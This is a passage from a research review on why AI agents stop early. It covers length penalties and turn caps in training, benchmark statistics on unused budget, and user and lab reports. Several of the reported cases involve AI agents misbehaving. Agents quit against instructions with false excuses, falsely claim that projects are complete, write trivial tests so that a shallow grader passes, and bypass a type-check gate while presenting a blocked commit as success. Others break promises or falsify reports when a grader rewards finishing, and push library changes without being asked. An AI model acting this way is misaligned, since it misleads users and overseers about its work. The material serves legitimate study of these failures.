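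Other penalties have shortened answers to almost nothing. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a "cosine" reward, which adjusts an answer's score along a smooth curve as its length grows. Over five tests, the average answer shrank from 697 tokens to 9, and accuracy fell from 15.9% to 9.5%. More than half of the remaining score came from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which the model got 25.8%, about what guessing among four options would give. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same kind of reward, and its reward kept rising while the answers shrank. When asked to solve an inequality, it wrote only the final answer in a box.

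Unlike Peng and colleagues' formula, these rewards add a separate length score to the correctness score, and wrong answers can receive it too. Wang and colleagues also tested the version that the Chinese lab Moonshot used for its model Kimi k1.5. In that version, among several attempts at the same question, the longest wrong answer loses half a point (before weighting) and the shortest loses nothing, so a model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by keeping it short.

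With this reward, Llama's answers to the AIME 2025 problems shrank from 876 tokens to 190. It solved none of these problems with or without the length reward. Its answers on MATH-500, where it had solved 29% of the problems, shrank by a similar proportion. We would expect the drop on AIME if the reward made giving up worthwhile, but the similar drop on MATH-500 means the reward may just have made the model briefer on all problems.

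### Penalties that keep the necessary work

A reward can shorten answers without making them less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to rate how concise solutions were and counted the rating only when the answer was correct. Llama's answers then averaged 425 tokens, 39% fewer than with a reward for correctness alone, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 16.4%. Peng and colleagues used a length penalty that compared correct answers only with one another and was weaker on questions the model often got wrong. Their model used 19% fewer tokens than the one without a penalty and was just as accurate.

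The shape of the penalty also matters. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave correct answers a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of their length. With a weight of 4, an answer of 300 tokens gets 0.07 more than one of 600, but an answer of 7,000 tokens gets only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. Their training algorithm does not divide by the spread of rewards within each group of answers, so it does not magnify these small differences.

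They compared this with a penalty based on an answer's length relative to other answers to the same question, which pushes the model to shorten long answers as strongly as short ones. Both versions started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and all the training problems were school mathematics.

| Version | Tokens on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12,816 | 54.7% |
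| Relative penalty | 9,721 | 48.7% |
| Fading bonus | 9,056 | 55.7% |

The test has only 30 problems, so the seven-point gap between the two trained versions is about two problems. Each figure does, however, average ten attempts per problem and three training runs. The model with the fading bonus wrote less but solved more, so a drop in length alone doesn't show that a model has learned to leave work undone.

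### Caps on turns and tokens

A length limit can favor early stopping even when the reward has no length penalty. The simplest kind gives zero reward to any attempt that exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, ThinkPrune, which tightens the limit over several rounds of training so that the model learns to compress its reasoning.

Peng and colleagues tested ThinkPrune with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On AIME25, the trained model wrote 8,879 tokens on average, 21% fewer than the model trained without a length limit, with the same accuracy. It had learned to write somewhat shorter answers, including in a test that allowed four times as many tokens as the limit. It had not learned to stop at a fixed point, since its AIME25 answers still averaged more than twice the limit.

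For coding agents, the cap is usually a number of turns. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to repair software. The agent earned a reward of 1 if its submitted repair passed the project's tests and 0 if it failed. Each attempt could last up to 60 turns and 65,536 tokens during training, and up to 150 turns and 131,072 tokens in the final evaluation. The lower limits kept costs down, since training requires several attempts at every task. Other developers of coding agents have also set lower limits for training than for evaluation.

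With ordinary reinforcement learning, the average attempt took 52 of the 60 turns allowed in training. If attempts that hit the limit score zero, an agent near the limit can gain by submitting a doubtful repair, as can a model near the end of its context window. The evaluation allowed 150 turns, so an agent at turn 58 would still have 92 left, and a habit of submitting around that point would make it stop early.

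Whether training creates this habit depends on how it scores attempts that hit the limit. Tang and colleagues do not give them a zero. They treat these attempts as unusable for training updates, in line with earlier work that left overlong attempts out of training. A small example shows the difference. Suppose that an agent makes four attempts at a task. One passes, one fails and two hit the limit. Each attempt's score relative to the group average determines whether training makes it more or less likely:

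| Treatment of attempts that hit the limit | Passed | Failed | Hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 each |
| Left out | +0.5 | −0.5 | no effect |

If runs that reach the 60-turn limit score zero, training discourages reaching the limit as much as it discourages submitting a bad repair. If training leaves those runs out, it penalizes only bad repairs, so a hasty submission is riskier than running out of turns, and the agent has no direct incentive to submit before the limit. A weaker pressure to do so remains, because every success that training reinforces took 60 turns or fewer.

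With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents ran tests 2.87 times per attempt at the start of the first pass through the training tasks and 1.58 times at the start of the second, a fall of 45%. Tests use up turns, so the agents may have run fewer because turns were capped, or because their repairs had improved. Tang and colleagues don't attribute the fall to a cause. Their training runs all had the same cap, so we can't tell from them how the cap affected what the agents learned.

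Part of the pressure to finish came from the harness. During training, another model designed additions to it, including reminders when 30, 12 and 5 turns remained. These prompted the agent to narrow its investigation and leave time to check and submit its repair. The first reminder came halfway through the 60 turns in training, but at turn 120 in the evaluation. An agent that wraps up after such a reminder may be following a prompt rather than a habit learned from reward.

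### Rewards that make output longer

Reinforcement learning has no general tendency to shorten output, so the fact that a model was trained with it is weak evidence that reward taught the model to stop early. The suggestion that length penalties explain early stops in Claude models therefore needs separate support.

Rewarding only correct answers often makes them longer. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) started with a Qwen model that had already learned to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning on correctness raised its average answer length from 2,116 tokens to 3,513 or 3,643, depending on the algorithm, and its accuracy from 62% to 65%. Most of the added length was on harder problems. With the algorithm that averaged 3,513 tokens, answers grew from 1,460 to 1,887 tokens on MATH 500 but from 2,159 to 5,131 on the more difficult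 Omni-MATH.

If working longer makes a correct answer more likely and the reward doesn't penalize length, longer attempts receive more reward on average. The effect depends on the starting model. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B wrote 44% more after training with a reward for correctness than after training on example solutions, while a Mistral model's answers stayed at about 600 tokens. The DeepSeek model that Peng and colleagues used already wrote 6,612 tokens on average, and training without a length penalty reduced this to 6,061 while making it more accurate.

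Preference training has also lengthened output. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that longer answers accounted for much of its apparent benefit at the time. If the judges who pick the better answers favor long ones, training in effect rewards length. Yang and colleagues list this bias among the known problems of using language models as judges. LongWriter-Zero's training, described earlier, rewarded length explicitly and produced longer texts.

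A reward meant to limit length can increase it. Song and colleagues tested LCPO, which weights the reward for a correct answer by how its length compares with that of a reference answer. With one algorithm, the model trained this way averaged 5,009 tokens, compared with 3,513 for the model trained on correctness alone. Its reasoning was also split into an average of 142 steps, up from 27, and 91% of them were in the shortest category. They think the penalty on tokens interfered with learning from correctness, so the model maintained its accuracy by taking many short steps.

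## Coding agents that quit against instructions

Some agents stop early even when the user has told them exactly when to stop. Ryan Greenblatt, who saw Claude Opus 4.5 end jobs just before its context window filled, also gave agents specific conditions for ending a job. In some runs the agent checked the conditions, found it had not met them, and stopped anyway with an excuse that made little sense. This tended to happen after a stretch without progress, although the agents could make more progress if he had them continue. Misjudging whether the work was finished can't explain these stops, because the agent had just found that it wasn't.

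Greenblatt saw early stops most often on large, difficult tasks, especially when he assigned them whole instead of in pieces. The agents skipped substantial parts despite strong instructions not to. This was somewhat more common on loosely specified tasks, but it also happened when the agent only had to improve a number it could easily measure. In his essay for Redwood Research, he adds that agents often claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on work that a program can't easily check.

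He bases this on heavy use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but gives no counts. Changing the harness and the instructions mostly worked around the problem, though it could reappear elsewhere in the same setup. When he asked the models about the behaviour, their answers often identified it as undesirable, so the problem was not simply a misunderstanding of what users want.

### Greenblatt's explanations

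Greenblatt proposes the context limit as one of several causes. It can't easily explain all the early stopping, because he often saw Opus 4.6 stop when its million-token window was far from full.

He also suspects that training penalized length, time or cost. On tasks like his, an agent in training might have scored higher by stopping sooner than he would like. Training tasks are usually shorter, and a grader can measure the resources used by further work more easily than the small gains it brings. This fits the stops that followed a stretch without progress, when the score had stopped rising and further work could only add to the penalty. But people also give up when they are stuck, and a model could have learned that from their writing.

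The penalties in the previous section shortened answers most on easy problems, whereas Greenblatt sees early stops mostly on hard ones. This mismatch doesn't rule out length penalties as a cause, because those penalties applied only to correct answers. If a grader gives partial credit for a long job, a length penalty can favour stopping at any difficulty once progress slows. A length penalty alone still doesn't explain the poor excuses, because something else in the reward would have to favour false reasons for stopping, or at least not penalise them.

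Greenblatt gives another example in which reward may have taught a model to ignore an instruction. When he told Opus 4.6 to answer maths problems without reasoning first, it complied on easy problems but often reasoned anyway on hard ones. He presumes that in training, a correct answer scored better than an incorrect one even if it broke the required format. The model did more work than he had asked for, so a habit of overriding instructions doesn't necessarily make output shorter.

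Early stops could also arise without any preference for stopping. Suppose an agent checks 40 times during a job whether it has finished, and is wrong 2% of the time in either direction. One wrong "done" ends the job, so about 55% of jobs end too soon (1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55). When the work is complete, a wrong "not done" only adds one step before the agent checks again, for an average of about 0.02 extra steps per job. A user would see many early stops and almost no late ones, even though the agent's judgment was not biased.

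Greenblatt doubts that this explains most of what he saw, because agents stopped early even when he told them to be very thorough, and he had not seen any that were absurdly thorough. The lack of absurdly thorough agents is weak evidence if the errors are independent, since the calculation predicts few overlong runs. It is stronger evidence if an agent misjudges the size of a job at the start and never revises its estimate, because some runs should then go on far too long. The agents that found that their conditions had not been met and stopped anyway are better evidence against this explanation.

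Agents may also quit because developers train models to avoid infinite loops, in which they repeat the same output or action endlessly. Greenblatt suggests that models may generalize this training to any situation that resembles being stuck, and he has sometimes seen them try hard to avoid loops. This could explain why an agent quits after several failed attempts to improve a metric, but not why it skips parts of a large task without trying them.

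Written notes may make the problem worse on projects that pass between several agents. One agent exaggerates the quality of the work, or convinces itself that nothing more is needed, and writes that the whole project is complete and in great shape when only its own part is. Later agents read this and often keep believing it even when they find evidence against it. Greenblatt doesn't know why the opposite belief, that much more work remains, doesn't spread in the same way.

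A false note that the project is complete may persist longer than one that says much work remains, because later agents who believe it stop and never do the work that would expose the error. Agents who believe much remains keep working, which gives them a reason to correct the note. False notes of completion can therefore turn one early stop into many, but they don't explain why the first agent exaggerated its progress.

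### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Several readers replied to Greenblatt with their own explanations. One thought the agents were mostly ending a story, as human writers do, which would mean the behavior comes from pretraining. As covered earlier, there is little evidence for that idea.

Another blamed a shortage of long documents and long reinforcement-learning attempts in training. This could explain why agents do better when Greenblatt breaks a task into pieces, because each piece is then a familiar length. But a lack of practice might just as well lead to mistakes or rambling as to stopping early. The small models that Newman and colleagues trained did stop too soon, though.

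A third reader had heard that graders in reinforcement learning commonly check only part of what a task asks for, which would reward unfinished work. To benefit, an agent would have to predict which requirements the grader checks, which is easiest if graders mostly check what a simple test can cover. This fits Greenblatt's impression that agents neglect work that is hard to check. The reader's claim is secondhand, though, and the reader didn't say how many training tasks have this flaw.

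Some users have the opposite complaint, that agents go ahead without being asked. One reader, who works on weather forecasting, asked Opus 4.6 for a script to run on another machine, and the model started to launch the job itself. When the same reader ended a chat with "bye for now I'm busy", a bot built on Opus 4.6 treated the message as permission to start computations it had just proposed. A colleague's agent, apparently running Opus 4.5, found that a software library lacked a feature, so it copied the library, changed it, pushed the change to the main version and reinstalled it. The reader guessed that developers had trained the models never to stop because early agents gave up so easily.

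*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that a model may learn inconsistent lessons from its training environments about when a user would want it to give up or refuse, so it may fall back on "obscenely single-minded task persistence".

These reports conflict with Greenblatt's less than they first seem to, because the same agent can launch a job without asking permission and leave half of another job undone. A grader that scores only the final result would encourage both behaviors if it gives no credit for a sensible question and full marks for partial work that looks complete. These reports do count against the idea that recent Claude models are generally reluctant to act.

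### An agent that sets its own easy test

Yuqian Fu develops the idea of the shallow grader further in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. While training and evaluating large agents with reinforcement learning, Fu saw them reason about "which tests the evaluation is probably going to run". The agents then wrote a couple of easy tests, passed them and declared the task done without covering unusual inputs or meeting the real requirement. On general office work, they guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, handed over something that barely met it.

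Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Fu's agents did not tamper with the grading. They predicted that it would be shallow and treated their work as finished once it could pass a shallow check. Such a check can be very easy to pass. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind's work on a training method called MONA, an agent wrote a test that gave a function an empty list and expected an empty list back, then wrote a function that always returned an empty list.

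Whether training strengthens this habit depends on what the real grader tests. Suppose a user wants a program to read dates in five formats, and the agent stops after testing one. If the grader tests only that format too, the agent gets full marks for a fifth of the work. If the grader tests all five, the attempt fails and training discourages the behaviour. Fu's account therefore holds only if graders that test part of the task were common enough in training, or if the agent could tell which tasks had them.

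Fu reports no counts and doesn't name the models. A harness that forced the agent to keep going reduced the problem a lot, as did better example data. But Fu says the cause is still unclear and the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. Even so, the written reasoning is more direct evidence of a link to grading than Greenblatt had, because the agents mentioned the tests before they stopped.

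How often agents think about a grader is less clear. In OpenAI research that Fu cites, a model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 2% of alignment tests before reinforcement learning and 20.6% after. On tests of ordinary capability, the share stayed at zero. In tests meant to represent real use, GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation in about 10% of conversations and GPT-5.1 in about 4%. Conversations in which a model suspects it is being evaluated could account for most early stopping only if early stopping were fairly rare.

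Models may also take grading into account without writing it down. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled. After enough rewarded attempts, an agent might also write an easy test and stop out of habit, no longer considering who will check the work.

A model can correctly recognize that it is being graded but misjudge what earns a good grade. OpenAI gives the example of a safety test in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may recognize the test but conclude that it should always follow instructions. Similarly, an agent could expect the grader or user to check its work only superficially when they will actually check it thoroughly.

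### Measuring whether a model follows the grader

If Fu is right, changing what a model believes about its grader should change its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested this for coding style and honesty. The paper, from OpenAI and the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

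They did not put the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might suspect a test and do what it thinks the evaluators want. Instead they trained the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented a false claim as fact. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies in how often they used a given style measured how far the model sided with the grader:

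gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of the style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too and change its style to please them. Højmark and colleagues also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law, which served as a control.

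To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this failure to incomplete training of that version.

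They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The balance between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. Comparing checkpoints within a single training run can identify the source of a behavior, and this comparison suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause of greater sensitivity to the grader.

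The trend was strong on short Python problems but weaker and mixed on a set of programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. These exercises are closer to the work that Greenblatt and Fu describe. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differed. The model may have recalled the invented documents less often during the exercises, or the exercises may elicit less reward-seeking.

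In the honesty experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. There were two copies of each checkpoint. One had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
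|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. Training a model to cheat on tests also made it side with the grader more. The average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had trained both models to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that these results match how strongly Redwood thought each model had taken to cheating.

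None of these experiments measured early stopping, but the honesty test suggests that reward-seeking can either encourage or discourage it. The honest choice in that test was to stop and admit that the task could not be done, and the late checkpoint was least likely to do so when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. A reward-seeking agent would quit early only if it believed that the grader would accept unfinished work.

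The same method could test this directly, with one set of documents describing a thorough grader and another describing a superficial one. However, training on the invented documents sometimes left models unable to produce a stop token, and Højmark and colleagues discarded the garbled outputs that resulted. Discarding outputs does little harm in a study of coding style, but it could distort the results of a study of stopping.

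### Ten, 51 or 258 errors

Another experiment did vary what a model was told about grading and measured whether it quit. It used a task from *Why do models task-game?*, in which an agent has to make a small change to a Python package and save it as a "commit" in the project's history. Before committing, the agent must set up an automatic check that blocks any commit while the package contains type errors, such as passing text to a function that takes a number. The prompt includes an instruction to fix any errors that come up. A reply without a tool call ends the session.

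The researchers gave the task to Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model that doesn't write out its reasoning before acting. They planted 10, 51 or 258 type errors and ran each version 100 times, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

| Errors in the package | 10 | 51 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that quit without committing | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Of those, runs with no edits to fix errors | 1 (2%) | 50 (78%) | 71 (93%) |
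| Median steps before quitting | 56 | 20 | 17 |
| Commits that got around the check | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Honest commits | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The number of quits rose by 18, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The agent's behavior before quitting changed much more. With 10 errors, it had tried to fix something in nearly every run where it quit, but with 258, it nearly always quit without trying. Cheating did not clearly increase with the number of errors, although 100 runs per version could reliably detect only a change of about 19 percentage points or larger.

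In one run with 258 errors, the agent set up the check, tried to commit and got blocked. It then ended the session after 12 steps and presented the blocked commit as proof that the check worked, saying "that's exactly what we wanted". This resembles the poor excuses that Greenblatt describes. The researchers say that fixing all 258 errors would have taken more than 100 steps, but an agent that quit at step 17 still had 83 steps left to fix some of them.

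They interpret the quitting as a reflex triggered by the error count, because the model never estimated how much effort the repairs would take. But a model that doesn't write out its reasoning could have made that estimate without showing it, as Merzouk and colleagues' work on internal activity suggests.

The researchers then added a paragraph about grading to the version with 258 errors. In one condition, they told the agent it would get full credit for a clean commit and nothing for partial fixes. In the other, they told it that its score would be the share of errors it fixed, even if it never committed. No run received an actual reward. With all-or-nothing grading, 1 run in 100 began a repair that the type checker confirmed, compared with 2 in 100 without any grading paragraph. With partial credit, 41 in 100 did. None of those 41 finished, and 18 ran out of steps mid-repair. Both conditions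 had 12 commits that got around the check.

The count of 41 may include some runs that damaged the code. One partial-credit run scored 0.996 because the type checker reported only one remaining error. That was a syntax error, which usually prevents the checker from examining the rest of the code, and the agent wrote that type errors remained throughout the package. If the researchers counted repairs from the checker's totals, they could have mistaken a broken file for a successful repair. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1 run and 41, since 18 of the partial-credit runs were still making repairs when their steps ran out.

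We would expect this result from a model that learned from reward. Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent that fixes 100 of 258 errors gets the same reward as one that fixes none, so an agent that can't fix them all has no incentive to start, whereas partial credit rewards every fix.

A model that imitates people would respond in the same way. Students often attempt a question they can't complete if they know each step carries marks, and training text contains many accounts of people adjusting their effort to how others judge them. A model could learn this from pretraining or from example answers without receiving a reward. The partial-credit paragraph also clarified the task. Some agents had dismissed the errors as "not part of the requirements", and a score based on errors fixed made clear that they were. Telling the agent that every repair is useful, without mentioning credit, would show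 how much of the effect comes from that clarification.

The experiment therefore identifies the size of the job and the stated grading as triggers for quitting, but it can't show where the tendency came from because the model's training was the same in every condition. The model's own statements provide little evidence either, since it mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 partial-credit runs, compared with 19 of the all-or-nothing runs, in which it did far less work.

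### Early stopping in current models

Anthropic has reported early stopping in several of its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Fu quotes the 2025 card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses the term "agentic laziness" for models that stop prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners. In 2026, Anthropic's internal pilot users complained of "excessive hesitation and early stopping" in Claude Opus 4.8, which sometimes told them to go to bed.

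The cards also describe related failures that don't always involve stopping. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, lists examples from that model's card, including incomplete solutions based on wrong assumptions and a false claim to be monitoring code changes. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic identified six recurring kinds of failure in 886 real internal sessions. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that skips such a check may stop early because it never discovers that work remains.

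A more recent figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that the model quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This doesn't establish that the model stopped early in all of those tests, because an agent might also quit when an experiment appears impossible or unnecessary, or when it declines the task. Kowalski also describes two limits, one hidden and one disclosed, that users could mistake for a model quitting by itself.

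*Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, reports that the model sometimes ends its turn too soon on long tasks. It may list the remaining work, offer to continue, or give up at a routine problem such as a timeout. Anthropic suggests telling the model in the prompt not to stop while it still has work to do for the user. These endings are more open than the ones Greenblatt saw in Opus 4.5, since a list of remaining work at least shows the user that the job is unfinished.

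Fable 5.2 stops early more often at low and medium "effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks and how many tokens it uses. Developers can change this setting mid-conversation without changing the model, so effort is another trigger for early stopping. It may also be a clue to where the behavior comes from. If Anthropic trained the effort levels by penalizing length more heavily at lower settings, we would expect more early stops there. But the model could also have learned from examples of brief work, and the guide doesn't explain how Anthropic trained the levels.

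## Long research and software runs that end with budget unused

Greenblatt and Fu described agents that quit long jobs but didn't count them. Zheng and colleagues counted such cases in recorded runs from two benchmarks that give agents hours to work and let them submit many versions.

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 tasks that each start from something that works but performs poorly. In one task, an agent has two hours to speed up a program that takes 750 milliseconds to run. A human-written solution takes 100 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 cut the time to 18 milliseconds through 44 rounds of editing and measuring over about 40 minutes. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and then stopped. The other benchmark, FrontierSWE, has 34 tasks and allows up to 20 hours for each. One of them, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, is to rewrite the version-control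 program git in another programming language.

### How much time the agents left

Agents ended 65.6% of the 665 AutoLab runs mentioned earlier, at a median of 32% of the budget. The AutoLab runs used mostly newer models than Xu and colleagues' test. Of the 1,517 FrontierSWE runs, 77.4% ended before the 20-hour deadline, at a median of 53% of the time allowed. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but 98.5% of these early endings came shortly after a graded submission, so the agents probably chose to stop in most cases.

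Some agents stopped after reaching the maximum score, so not all of these runs were strictly early stops. An AutoLab task also has no natural end, because a program can usually be made a little faster. The figures measure unused time, which is easier to count than work left undone.

The seven models on AutoLab used the same harness but differed widely in how long they worked:

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of budget used | Points gained per budget of working time |
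|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 118.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 122.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 64.7 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 59.9 |

The last column leaves out the first 5% of the budget. The two models that stopped earliest, Gemini and GPT-5.5, made the fastest progress while they worked. This is partly because gains come faster early in a run, when they did most of their work. But between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs of every model were still going, Gemini was still the fastest and GPT-5.5 the third fastest. So a general inability to make progress can't explain why they stopped first.

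### Stopping after handing in work

Zheng and colleagues looked for what precedes a stop by comparing repeated runs of one model on one task at the same point in the budget, to within 2.5%. The runs were matched this way, so differences in task difficulty, model ability or elapsed time can't explain why one stops and another continues.

When two such runs had lasted equally long, the one that had gone longer without improving its score was less likely to stop. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents quit when they stop making progress. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of stopping by about 0.59 on AutoLab and 0.65 on FrontierSWE. For example, suppose two AutoLab runs have each lasted 50 minutes, and one last improved its score 5 minutes ago and the other 20 minutes ago. The second run would have only about a third of the first's odds of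 stopping (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

Recent submissions explain why agents were more likely to stop after an improvement. A score can improve only when the agent submits something, so a recent improvement always means a recent submission. Once the researchers accounted for the time since the last submission, recent improvement no longer predicted stopping, but a recent submission still did. Each doubling of the time since the last submission lowered the stopping probability by roughly 1.1 percentage points per step on AutoLab and 1.8 on FrontierSWE. For comparison, the average stopping probability on AutoLab was about 2.6% per step, since agents ended 65.6% of runs and the average run lasted about 25 of the 40 steps.

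The agent's last submission before it stopped set a new best score 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for other submissions in the same runs.

Results still had some influence on when agents stopped. On AutoLab, agents stopped within one step of 6% of the submissions that set a new best, compared with 14% to 16% of the others. On FrontierSWE, a submission that passed the median final score of other models raised the chance of stopping by about seven percentage points. The agents couldn't see that median, but they may have recognized a respectable result.

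Handing in work may also result from a decision to stop rather than cause it, because an agent that plans to finish will tidy up and save its work first. On AutoLab, agents stopped within one step of saving a version 31% of the time when its description suggested wrapping up, and less than 5% of the time otherwise. Either way, agents did not generally wait until progress had ended before stopping.

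### What more time would have gained

For each run that ended early, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs of the same model and task that were still going and had a score within five points. By the deadline, these runs had gained 4.8 more points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

The benchmarks keep each run's best score, so extra time can't lower it and should raise the average somewhat. The runs that continued may also have had a promising idea that the stopped ones lacked. Stricter matching on AutoLab, including on recent progress, still showed gains of 4.7 to 8.4 points, but it can't account for plans the agents didn't state.

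Forcing a stopped agent to continue would be a better test. The researchers cite an example from another benchmark, in which the harness pushed agents to keep going after they declared their work complete. Scores rose by 7% to 25%, but in only three selected runs.

### Few signs of worry about time

AutoLab's records include the agent's final message. Zheng and colleagues sorted the messages from 443 stops with simple text rules and checked how often another run of the same model and task later did better:

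| Final message | Share of stops | Another run did better |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that the work was complete | 86.7% | 39.6% |
| Announced a next step, but the turn ended | 5.0% | 68.2% |
| Wrote a tool call as ordinary text | 4.3% | 70.6% |
| Waited for approval from an absent user | 1.6% | not given separately |

The last three rows account for about 11% of the apparent stops. They are mostly accidents, such as a run ending because the model sent a message without a tool call, rather than decisions that the work was finished.

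Worry about running out of time does not seem to be the general cause of early stopping, since we would expect it to make agents check the clock more often and stop closer to the limit. Agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of all runs, and only 3.4% of the stops they chose themselves came with a message that mentioned time. On AutoLab, half of the stops agents chose came before a third of the budget had passed.

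This evidence is weaker for worry about tokens, which can run short while plenty of time remains. An agent could also hurry without mentioning it. However, the link between recent improvement and stopping persisted on AutoLab when the researchers accounted for context length and recent tool calls. They did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the best-documented context anxiety, so these results don't contradict what Cognition saw.

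When the agents chose to stop, they claimed about a quarter of the time to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. These claims were somewhat informative, since another run later did better in 24% of those cases, compared with 46% for other claims of completion.

### Two ways to learn "hand in, then end"

An agent could learn by imitation to end its run after submitting work. In a demonstration of a software repair, the agent finds the fault, changes the code, submits the change and stops. A model trained on thousands of these demonstrations has almost no examples of work continuing after submission.

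Reinforcement learning could teach the same habit. In many training tasks, submitting triggers grading and ends the attempt, so later work can't earn reward. A cap on turns would add pressure to submit before the cutoff. On AutoLab, an agent can save a version and keep working, but a model trained in either way may still treat submitting as the end of the task.

Harnesses designed for repairs seem to make models stop early. When Xu and colleagues tried mini-SWE-agent, which was built mainly for making a single change to existing code, models tended to submit too soon. They added a prompt that included "DO NOT submit at first pass". Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 out of 1 with this prompt, compared with 0.21 in another harness, and each run cost about five times as much. Because the harness and the prompt both differed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the instruction.

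In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) show that imitation alone can move an agent's stopping point. They cut Qwen3.6-27B's own repair sessions where the same version of the code had passed the agent's tests twice, and put a submission at each cut. This gave 215 examples of stopping, to which they added 896 examples of continuing from earlier points. Across six training runs, the trained agent cost an average of 30% less to run on 256 other tasks. It solved 1.2 percentage points fewer tasks, though the true loss could be larger or smaller.

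Training on the same sessions without the added endings saved nothing, so the savings came from the endings. When the researchers placed the endings at random earlier points, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. This experiment is a closer counterpart to *LongWriter* for agents than the one with shortened sessions, because it deliberately varied where the examples ended. It used no reward, but Qwen3.6-27B had already gone through its original training, so the result shows that examples can change when a model stops, not how commercial models acquired their habits.

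Agents often keep working on tasks they can't complete. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. On average, the agents had enough evidence of the obstacle by about step 7.5 but then made 38.9 more tool calls. They reached a framework limit, usually the 80-step budget, in 34% of runs, although they could have ended by reporting that their work was unverified. Two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, while Kimi K2.5 did in at least 85% of runs.

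When the researchers added a tool for asking a human for help, the share that reached a limit fell to 6.7%. This fits the idea that agents look for something to hand in before they stop, since a help request gave them something to hand in. But the instructions that came with the tool also told agents when to ask for help, and that alone may have caused the drop.

### Continuing after the repair is correct

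On shorter tasks, agents often do the reverse and work on after they have succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later tested each version with the benchmark's hidden tests. Their main comparison used two open models on two sets of real software faults, one in Python and one in nine programming languages. These are the medians for runs that ended with a correct repair:

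| | Qwen3-Coder, Python | Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | Laguna-XS.2, Python | Laguna-XS.2, nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct version (step) | 30 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
| End of run (step) | 48 | 54 | 95 | 108 |
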